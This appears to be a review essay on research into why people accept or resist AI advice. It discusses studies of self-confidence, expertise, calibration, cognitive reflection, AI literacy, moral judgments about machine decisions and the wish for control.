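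Participants asked for advice on 81 per cent of the events. One standard deviation more confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five (B = 1.64), and the same increase in confidence in themselves divided the odds by about five (B = −1.68). For someone with an 80 per cent chance of asking, the increase in confidence in the AI raises that chance to about 95 per cent, while the increase in self-confidence lowers it to about 43 per cent.

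The researchers measured reliance by the cosine similarity between each participant's plan and the AI's advice. This method represents the two texts as lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match, with a score near 1 meaning that the plan closely resembled the advice. Among participants who had asked for advice, those with more confidence in themselves wrote plans less like it (B = −0.03), and those with more confidence in the AI wrote plans more like it (B = 0.02). Both effects were in the predicted direction but tiny, at two or three hundredths of the scale for each standard deviation of confidence.

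This may be partly because people had already used their confidence to decide whether to ask for the advice. Many who felt sure of themselves never saw it, so this analysis left them out. Similarity is also a crude measure of reliance, because nobody who saw the advice had written a plan first. Even among people who declined the advice, 5 per cent of plans were more than 80 per cent similar to it.

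General attitudes predicted how much advice people asked for less well than beliefs about the task did. At the end of the study, people who rated themselves as good planners had asked for less advice, and people who said the AI had helped with these particular plans had asked for more. Comfort with relying on AI for important decisions and belief in its general accuracy did not detectably improve the prediction. This fits the relative-confidence view, although people who had seen the advice were in a better position to call it helpful.

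Confidence can also result from taking advice. In a second experiment with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues chose at random who would see advice, and those who saw it had more confidence in the AI afterwards. The abstract also reports a rise in self-confidence, but people who started with average self-confidence ended up equally confident with or without advice (p = 0.999). Self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence afterwards less strongly among people who saw advice, so the advice seems to have raised self-confidence in those who began unsure and lowered it in those who began sure.

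### Confidence in a single answer

A cleaner test uses questions with right answers and compares people's first answers with their last. Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, had 216 people in the United Kingdom judge whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match, 20 times each. Participants rated their confidence in each first answer from 0 to 100. They saw a model's prediction only when it differed from their answer. This happened 2,669 times, and they switched to the model's prediction in 45 per cent of those cases.

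The study was mainly about feature selection, the choice of which facts a model uses to make predictions. Participants learned that an algorithm, human experts or both together had selected the features, though the advice was the same in every case. When participants could choose the method, they picked the combination 48 per cent of the time, experts 32 per cent and the algorithm 20 per cent. But the method had no detectable effect on how often they followed the advice.

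Each extra point of confidence lowered the chance of switching by 0.49 percentage points, so a person who was 90 per cent sure would be about 20 percentage points less likely to switch than one who was 50 per cent sure. Neither half of the General Attitudes towards AI scale significantly predicted switching.

Older participants switched less, by 0.36 percentage points per year of age, or about 11 points over 30 years. Participants who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, also switched less. The openness result is surprising if openness means readiness to try new technology, and it may well be chance, because openness was one of 12 personal characteristics analyzed and its p-value was 0.035. The evidence for age is somewhat stronger (p = 0.017), but age had no correlation with reliance in the event-planning study (r = 0.00) and almost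 none in the photograph experiment (r = −0.05).

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of confidence with visual logic puzzles. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 42 per cent. The study had only 27 participants, and the analysis was exploratory.

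A person's confidence can change from one puzzle to the next, and these analyses mix such changes with differences between people. They are therefore better evidence for the rule as a description of individual decisions than for the claim that generally self-confident people resist AI. In the photograph experiment, where each person made one estimate, initial confidence did not predict how much weight people gave the advice (p = 0.37).

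### Choosing between the algorithm and oneself

Logg and colleagues asked participants to estimate where an American state ranked by number of airline passengers, and let them choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of the participants, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, while 66 per cent chose it over their own.

Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72). But participants rated their own estimates at 2.86 on average and another participant's at 2.53, so the algorithm's lead was smaller when they compared it with themselves. Because the researchers assigned the comparison at random, this is good evidence that people's view of the alternative matters, and that some apparent algorithm aversion is really a high opinion of oneself. It doesn't show that the difference in confidence explains the whole 22-point drop,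 since people may also like to earn a bonus by their own effort.

### Whether people use advice, and how much

Vodrahalli and colleagues also divide advice-taking into two steps in their activation-integration model. Activation is whether a person uses the advice at all, and integration is how far they then change their answer. The researchers counted someone as activated if they moved the answer slider by at least 3.5 per cent of its width.

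Participants' beliefs about whether the AI or the average person was better at the task affected only whether they revised their first answer. Their odds of revising were 28 per cent higher for each standard deviation by which they more strongly favoured the source of their advice. Among those who did revise, this belief had no detectable relationship with the size of the change. Confidence in the first answer had a larger effect, with each additional standard deviation lowering the odds of revising by 44 per cent.

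The paper concludes that confidence also reduces how far people move once they are activated. This is less certain because this part of the analysis measured the change in people's certainty about their original answer. People who are already nearly certain have little room to become more so, and would show smaller increases even if they gave the advice as much weight as everyone else.

Beliefs about the AI also had a less stable effect than self-confidence. The effect was similar in Britain and the United States but not statistically detectable in the Asian sample. In the art task, it disappeared when the researchers described the advice as 65 per cent accurate and reversed when they described it as 95 per cent accurate. Perhaps people who have just read an accuracy figure rely less on their own impression of what AI can do.

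### Experts and people who feel expert

If confidence in their own judgment makes people resist AI advice, experts should resist it more than others do, because they have reason to think they are right. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online workers on four questions, including whether Britain would begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts after seeing the algorithm's advice were less accurate than the online workers' forecasts.

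The analysis used job experience and did not measure confidence, although the result is often attributed to experts' overconfidence. The groups also differed in other ways, and 67 of the 70 professionals were men. Two of the four questions, about a man's weight and Tesla's deliveries, had little to do with national security. A professional who followed the rule should have taken more advice on those two, but the analysis combined all four questions, so it can't show whether this happened.

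Doctors show a similar pattern. Vodrahalli and colleagues studied 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy skin lesions. Those with about nine more years of practice had less than half the odds of revising an answer, but when dermatologists did revise, experience had no detectable effect on how much they changed it. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists also relied less on AI.

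Resisting AI advice helps when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones, so experience protected them only partly.

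Findings from studies of language models are less clear. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked the model less useful questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement with GPT-4. Seniority may not matter in the same way. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the benefit did not differ significantly between intermediate and senior doctors (p = 0.10), but with 42 doctors the study could easily have missed a difference.

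People who feel expert may respond differently to the same AI, even without real expertise. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make repeated personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised every time or sometimes withheld its advice. The researchers chose at random when it would withhold advice and kept the quality of the advice the same. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves financial experts more likely to accept the rest, but tended to make other people less likely to accept it.

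Self-described experts accepted less and less of the AI's advice when it advised them every time, even though all of the advice was sound and they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own view. If so, people's confidence in themselves relative to the AI doesn't fully explain whether they follow its advice, because a person can tire of weighing the advice against their own answer and fall back on that answer without changing their mind about who is more likely to be right.

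### When people misjudge themselves or the AI

People can also follow the rule faithfully and still do badly if they misjudge whether they or the AI is more likely to be right. Suppose Ben thinks he is right 85 per cent of the time but, like Anna, is right only 60 per cent of the time. Following the rule, Ben keeps his own answer whenever the AI disagrees and gets 60 of 100 patients right, while Anna always switches and gets 75 right. If Ben had put his accuracy at 70 per cent, he would still have switched and done as well as Anna.

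Kornowicz and Thommes's results look like such a reversal:

| | Cardiovascular disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 63% | 46% |
| Model right when it disagreed | 53% | 69% |
| Participants switched to the model | 54% | 38% |

Participants followed the model less on football, even though they did worse than coin-flipping there and the model was most useful to them. They may have felt that they knew football, or that a computer suits medical data better. Nobody told them how accurate they or the model were, so they had little else to base their decisions on.

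Telling people how accurate an AI is does not fully stop them from relying too much on their own judgement. Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants solved only 37 per cent of the puzzles alone, but rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5. After seeing the AI's answers, they solved only 50 per cent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that both its own participants and professional radiologists gave weight to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. It suggests that overconfidence may make people's first judgements too extreme and then lead them to give those judgements too much weight when they receive advice.

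If the rule fails because people are miscalibrated, those with accurate confidence should gain more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this with data from 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI raised their average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09 to 90.61 per cent. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about 0.49 points more. An earlier experiment with laypeople, which Martin co-authored, found the same pattern. But the radiologist result is fragile, because it was not significant in the largest of the three groups alone or when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration.

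People can also underrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, participants who had worked without AI scored almost one point higher on a six-question test than they had predicted. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time but thinks the figure is 70 per cent would defer to Anna and Ben's AI and become less accurate. Even when people misjudge their overall ability, though, they may have a useful sense of which answers are doubtful. For participants in the same group with at least one right and one wrong answer, a right answer had on average a 75 per cent chance of ranking above a wrong one in confidence, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

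Beliefs about the AI can be wrong as well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much AI would help with simple tasks. They predicted they would use it for 33 per cent of the tasks, but people who actually did the tasks used it for 47 per cent and saved no detectable time or effort.

Correcting people's view of their own ability has had mixed results. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who had overestimated their performance relied on AI more appropriately after a tutorial that corrected their self-assessment. People who had underestimated themselves also came to see their ability more accurately, but they then relied on the AI less appropriately and performed worse. A more accurate view of one's average ability does not tell a person which particular answers to keep. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that people rely on AI advice too little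 overall and, as a separate problem, are poor at telling when it is right. Making overconfident people less sure of themselves could fix the first problem without fixing the second.

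## Thinking style, ability and knowledge of AI

People usually have to check advice to tell whether it is right, and checking takes effort. According to the thinking-style view, people follow bad advice mostly because they don't check it. Those who enjoy hard thinking, or are good at it, should therefore accept fewer wrong answers from an AI. They should accept right answers about as often as anyone else, because checking a right answer gives them no reason to reject it. People who trust an AI more tend to accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

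Psychologists measure the willingness to think, called need for cognition, separately from thinking abilities such as fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. The Cognitive Reflection Test draws on both willingness and ability, because each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

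Knowledge of AI might also help, since people who know how AI systems fail may have a better idea of which answers to check.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the view in three experiments. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, and "cognitive offloading" as using an AI as an aid while continuing to reason.

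In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each tried to solve seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. Instructions that participants did not know about (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) made the assistant randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answer.

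Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Their accuracy depended heavily on what it was set to answer:

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

When participants consulted the assistant, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence, which they rated at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent among those who worked alone. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident.

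The 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates how much people deferred. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for a first answer before showing them the advice, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own.

Comparison with the group that worked alone gives a rough estimate of how often the advice changed an answer. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but participants consulted the assistant on only 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the others, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did consult it (14.3 / 0.528). So wrong advice seems to have turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of these cases. In most of the other cases where participants gave the assistant's wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

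### Who accepted the wrong answers

After the puzzles, participants completed short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. Shaw and Nave then calculated how each score was related to following the assistant when participants had consulted it and it was wrong. The odds ratios are per standard deviation:

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Chance of following, starting from 80% |
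|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 1.79 to 6.73 | 93% |
| Need for cognition | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.51 | 75% |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.44 | 48% |

The last column converts the ratios into percentages. An 80 per cent chance of following the wrong answer means odds of 4 to 1. For someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, the odds are 4 × 0.23, or 0.92 to 1, which is a 48 per cent chance. The statistical model allows for differences between people and between puzzles, so the difference between groups of people would be somewhat smaller.

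Ability therefore strongly predicted resistance to wrong advice, while willingness had no detectable relationship with it. Trust was about as strong a predictor as ability, although Shaw and Nave measured it after the task. The scores were only weakly correlated with one another (between −0.19 and 0.18), so trust and ability seem to be largely separate reasons why people differ.

However, intelligent people may have resisted the AI's advice simply because they could solve the puzzles. Someone who has already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject "10 cents" without being in the habit of checking what an AI says. If so, the result for ability fits the relative-confidence view just as well.

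People who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition had 35 per cent lower odds of consulting the assistant at all. They also solved more of the puzzles that the assistant got wrong (odds ratio 1.86), apparently in part because they had not consulted it. A related trait, the desire for a definite answer rather than continued uncertainty, did not predict who consulted the assistant. But among people who did consult it, those with a stronger desire for a definite answer were more likely to adopt the assistant's answers (odds ratio 2.11, lower confidence limit 1.05).

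The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Trust again predicted following the assistant, but neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition did. This does not necessarily contradict the first experiment, because the analysis combined right and wrong advice. If people who think well accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the two differences can cancel out. The time limit did not detectably change how any of the three characteristics was related to following the assistant.

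Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from all their experiments, a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7 per cent of the time, which the researchers count as offloading, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 per cent of the time.

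In this larger sample, need for cognition did predict surrender. The odds of surrender rather than offloading were about half as high for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition (odds ratio 0.46), and lower still for people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence (0.37). Excluding cases where people rejected the advice but were still wrong, about 79% of cases were surrender. That share would be about 63% for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, and about 58% for people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence.

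These labels describe final answers, and nobody observed the thinking behind them. Someone who carefully checked the assistant's explanation for a wrong answer and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while someone who accepted a right answer without thinking does not. Since offloading requires a correct answer, people who are good at the puzzles will qualify for it more often.

In another pooled result, people with more need for cognition had a smaller gap in accuracy between puzzles where the assistant was right and puzzles where it was wrong (p = 0.032). This is weaker evidence that they checked the assistant's answers, because someone who never opens the chat checks nothing and has no gap.

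### What payment and feedback changed

If people accept wrong answers because they don't bother to check, giving them a reason to check should help. In the third experiment, 450 online participants could use the assistant on all but one puzzle. Shaw and Nave randomly chose 238 of them to receive 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and to learn after each puzzle whether they had been right.

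These participants rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent. They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the thinking-style view predicts when people try harder. If feedback had only made them distrust the assistant, they would have accepted fewer right answers.

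Payment and feedback also helped when people worked without advice. On the one puzzle that everyone attempted without the assistant, 64.2 per cent of the paid group were right, compared with 42.4 per cent of the others. So the paid group may have rejected more wrong advice largely because they solved more of the puzzles themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even with both, people accepted 58 per cent of the wrong answers they received when they asked the assistant for help.

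### People who pass decisions to others

Reading time is a more direct sign than a final answer of whether people checked the advice. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to decide whether statements about food were facts or myths. For each statement, participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. To raise the stakes, the researchers asked them to imagine preparing a pamphlet for a children's health organisation.

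Participants also completed a questionnaire about how they usually make decisions. It measures vigilance (searching for information thoroughly before deciding), hypervigilance (deciding in a rushed and anxious way) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to someone else).

People who scored higher on buckpassing were more likely to look at ChatGPT's verdict, spent less time on its explanations and said they relied on it more. Those who scored higher on vigilance spent longer on the explanations. Both findings fit the thinking-style view. Because the questionnaire asks about decisions in general, they also suggest that some people's response to AI is part of a wider habit that has little to do with AI itself.

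Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI. Their evidence does not establish this, because people reported their own reliance on AI, and time on a page does not show that they judged the explanation well. Buckpassing is also not always a failure to think, since a person could agree with the questionnaire statement "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me" after thinking carefully about who knows more.

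### Does knowing about AI make people more or less willing to use it?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that between 64 and 74 per cent of people in each of four groups expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

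Their own research mostly found the opposite. Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests about how AI works, where companies use it and what its limits are. They compared the scores with receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use AI. The correlations below follow from the regression results in the paper:

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
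|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools over six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

Similarly, in a comparison of 27 countries, people in countries with more AI expertise were less positive about AI products. The relationship weakened but remained after the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, education and income.

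People with low AI literacy preferred AI even though they rated it as less capable, and feared it more, than people with high literacy did. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. In the sample of US adults, seeing AI as magical statistically accounted for between a tenth and a third of the relationship between literacy and preference for AI, so other causes probably matter too.

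The relationship also depends on the task. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for ten tasks. One group considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. In this group, preference for AI was about 0.35 points lower on a seven-point scale for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. The other group considered more mechanical tasks from the same fields, such as checking a news outlet's sources, and their preference for AI was about 0.24 points higher for each additional standard deviation. Many tasks in research on AI advice, such as estimating a weight or spotting a disease on a scan, look more like the mechanical tasks.

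*Personalized to Persuade*, from May 2026, found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on it more. Its 407 British participants read about a fictional city threatened by floods. Experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, and participants approved or rejected that budget. They then talked with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, participants decided on the budget again.

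Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. Participants who rated themselves more familiar with seven AI-related terms were more likely to side with the assistant (standardised coefficient 0.18) but trusted its competence less (−0.14). *Personalized to Persuade* offers two untested explanations. People who feel knowledgeable may overrate their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may use an argument they find helpful without thinking highly of its source.

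The two papers differ in how they measured knowledge of AI and in which outcomes they studied. *Personalized to Persuade* raises the possibility that people who say they are familiar with AI are more confident than knowledgeable. Tully and colleagues asked what people had used or would like to use, but did not test whether anyone followed advice. In the flood scenario, participants weighed an AI's arguments against those of human experts, and neither side had the correct answer. The people who changed their minds may have been gullible or open to a reasonable objection. The results therefore don't show whether knowledge of AI helps people reject bad advice.

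*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an older and much larger study, suggests that people with moderate knowledge of AI may defer to it most. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

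Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to be overconfident about it, and people with a lot to rely on it appropriately. They combined familiarity, experience and knowledge into an index from 0 to 1. In their model, the chance that a person changed their answer after advice from an AI was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

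The fall in switching is less certain than these numbers suggest. Nobody scored above 0.86 on the index, and at that score the published coefficients give about a 19 per cent chance of switching, close to where the curve starts. The modelled curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the model implies that for most people more background went with more switching. In the simple averages, switching peaked at a lower score, near the middle of the sample.

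The index also mostly measures exposure. The knowledge quiz contributed only a fifth of it, and just 25 of 9,016 people got both quiz questions fully right. The results count changed answers without separating good changes from bad ones, so they can't show that people with the most background relied on AI appropriately. These people may have been better at spotting errors, or more reluctant to change their minds.

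### Reflective people and the choice of an adviser

Several studies have found that careful thinkers lean more towards algorithmic advice than other people do. Yang's *Who resists algorithmic advice?* reports four studies, with 2,450 people in total, in which those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test wanted more of their advice to come from an algorithm and less from a person.

*Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI* (Yang and Gosline, 2019) describes how the measure worked in four smaller samples. Participants imagined, for example, that they needed help managing an investment portfolio, and chose what share of the advice should come from an algorithm rather than a human. Most of the correlations with reflection scores were between 0.20 and 0.25, though one was close to zero (0.02). Participants received no advice, so these results concern which source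 people would choose, not whether they would follow the advice.

Expected accuracy seems to explain part of why more reflective people prefer algorithms. In *Press '1' to speak to a machine*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, Yang found that, compared with people who reflected more, people who relied on intuition thought human advisers were more accurate. The link between reflection and preferring algorithms remained after adjusting for education, comfort with technology and previous experience with AI.

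The same people can show both this preference and the pattern in the puzzle results. Someone may prefer an algorithm to a human financial adviser because algorithms have a better record, but still reject its advice to put all their savings into one company. Choosing a good source and checking its individual answers are different tasks, and careful thinking can help with both.

The studies also differed in the alternative to using AI. Participants in Yang's studies chose between an algorithm and another person, while those in the puzzle experiments could ask the AI or work out the answer themselves. People who enjoy thinking may well prefer an algorithm to a human adviser but prefer their own reasoning to both, which would explain why people with more need for cognition consulted the assistant less. Logg and colleagues' participants also chose the algorithm less often when the alternative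 was their own judgment than when it was someone else's.

Stackpole reports in *AI ain’t for everyone*, an article from MIT's business school, that Gosline's team was also looking into whether reflective people are more vulnerable to biased algorithms. They would be if they chose algorithms for good reasons and then stopped checking them.

### How the adviser's error rate affects who looks wise

Researchers also influence which traits look like good judgement by choosing how often the AI is wrong. For example, three people might each get 60 of 100 questions right without help. The first accepts every AI answer, and the second ignores them all. The third checks each answer, accepts all the right ones, and corrects half of the wrong ones.

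| | Correct when the AI is right 50 times in 100 | Correct when the AI is right 90 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 90 |
| Ignores everything | 60 | 60 |
| Checks and corrects half the errors | 75 | 95 |

The person who ignores everything looks wiser than the person who accepts everything when the AI is the worse one, but foolish when it is the better one. Neither person has changed their behaviour or judged any answer on its merits. Checking helps with both AIs, but its advantage over blind acceptance shrinks from 25 questions with the worse AI to 5 with the better one. It would shrink further if we counted the time checking takes.

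Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, and so was the advice in the aircraft study if wrong recommendations were as common as right ones. Such frequent errors give researchers more mistakes to study, but they also make any trait that leads people to avoid the AI look protective. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

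Participants in the first experiment solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles with the unreliable assistant available, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 46 per cent without it. If they had behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would have solved about 67 per cent. The trusting participants who did worst when the assistant was wrong might have been among those who gained most with the more accurate assistant.

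People with better judgement should be more likely to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, however often it errs. This pattern appeared among the paid participants in the third experiment. The clearest results for fluid intelligence and need for cognition concern only wrong answers. Among the dermatologists, whose AI was usually right, need for cognition had no detectable relationship with reliance.

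## Moral values, the wish for control, and distrust of other people

When people choose between a human and an AI, they may consider who ought to decide as well as who is more likely to be right. A prisoner might believe that an AI would predict reoffending more accurately than a parole board, but still want the board to decide his case because he thinks only people should decide whether someone goes free. Another prisoner might think the AI is no more accurate than the board, but prefer it because he expects the board to be prejudiced against him.

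Researchers have used people's judgements about AI and about other people to explain both resistance and deference to AI. People may resist AI because they think it can't understand a moral decision, will overlook what is unusual about them, takes away their control or is dangerous. They may defer to it because they expect other people to treat them unfairly or incompetently.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied who made a decision, or on what terms, and compared average reactions. These experiments can show that a factor matters to people in general. To explain why one person resists AI and another doesn't, researchers also need to measure how much that factor matters to each person, which they have done less often.

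### Machines that can't think or feel

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, argue that people want moral decisions to come from someone with a full mind. Such a person can think and plan, which the paper calls agency, and can feel pain, fear or compassion, which it calls experience. In each experiment, about 240 participants read that either a human or a machine would make a decision, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5:

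| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and missile experiments, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result. Participants still objected more to the machine, so they were not just assuming it would choose differently. Later experiments found the same aversion when the decision turned out well.

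Participants also rated how well the decision-maker could think and feel. In the parole experiment, they gave the computer 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the human committee. Bigman and Gray then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much a third variable accounts for the relationship between two others. After they adjusted for these ratings, about 40 per cent of the difference in acceptability remained for parole, and no significant difference remained for the surgery or the missile strike. However, participants in the surgery and missile experiments had read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", so the researchers had partly supplied the belief they were testing.

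The experiments assigned the decider at random and measured beliefs about its mind, so they also provide some information about differences between people. The published coefficients imply that, among participants who judged the same decider, those who rated its capacity to feel one point higher found its role 0.26 points more acceptable in the surgery experiment and 0.41 points more acceptable in the missile experiment. But nearly everyone gave the machine the lowest possible rating for feeling, and about four-fifths of the variation came from participants judging the human doctor or officer. The result is therefore weak evidence about why some people accept machines that others reject. Participants in these two experiments also rated acceptability before they rated the decider's mind, and people who dislike a decision may afterwards see less feeling in whoever made it.

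A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that people reject machines because machines can't feel. Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, but this did not reduce people's aversion to it. Greater expertise reduced the aversion, but only when the researchers made the machine's advantage especially obvious. Limiting the machine to giving advice also reduced it.

### The sense of being a special case

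A patient may accept that an AI diagnoses most people correctly and still think it will be wrong about her, because she considers her body or circumstances unusual. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge proposed that this worry, which they called uniqueness neglect, drives resistance to medical AI. They found stronger resistance among people who saw themselves as more unique. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the patient was someone else.

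This concern is partly about accuracy, since the patient expects the machine to make a mistake in her case. She could have it without believing that a human has any special right to decide. Pezzo and Beckstead replied in 2020 that patients prefer an AI to a human provider as long as the AI is better. Longoni and colleagues could accept this for patients who believe the AI would be better for them in particular. The two sides disagree mainly about how readily people infer from an AI's good average record that it will do well in their own case.

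### The wish to keep control

People may also resist AI because they want the final say. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested this in *Beyond algorithm aversion* by asking participants to choose between a human expert and an algorithm, giving the same kinds of information about both. Each could either advise the participant or make the decision. In two experiments about investing, each also promised a return of 3 or 21 per cent, so a participant might choose between an expert who only advises and promises 3 per cent, and an algorithm that decides and promises 21 per cent. In the third experiment, about dating, the expert and the algorithm picked a partner with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy.

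Participants gave their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how much of the variance in preference went with each feature, first when the algorithm offered it and then when the expert did:

| Experiment | Higher return or accuracy | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 25.5% and 20.1% | 1.4% and 2.0% |
| Investing £1 | 24.8% and 21.4% | 0.5% and 0.0% (neither significant) |
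| Imagined dating service | 10.1% and 7.5% | 14.8% and 13.3% |

Control hardly mattered for investments but mattered more than accuracy for dating. The average preference was 5.55, clearly in favour of the algorithm, when only the algorithm left the final say to the participant, and 2.22 when only the expert did.

People therefore wanted control over the human matchmaker about as much as over the algorithm. A wish for control is a reason to resist AI only when the AI leaves people less control than the alternative would. It can lead them to reject an AI that decides for them, but also to choose an AI adviser over a domineering human.

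Schaap and colleagues assigned the level of control at random, so their results are good evidence that control influences choices. But they did not measure how much each participant wanted control in general, so they can't show that people who want more control are more likely to resist AI. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the three reported samples add up to 631.

The £1 experiment is more realistic than the other two, but its stakes were tiny. Participants who kept the final say could cancel the investment and keep their pound, and everyone else received £1.21. Someone willing to let an algorithm invest a pound might still want to approve every transaction involving their pension.

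### Political conservatism

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 online workers how socially conservative they were and how comfortable they would be relying on AI. They measured conservatism but did not try to change it. After adjusting for age, gender, income and education, they found that more conservative people were less comfortable with AI for medical diagnosis (standardised coefficient −0.13), for driverless cars (−0.19) and in general (−0.15).

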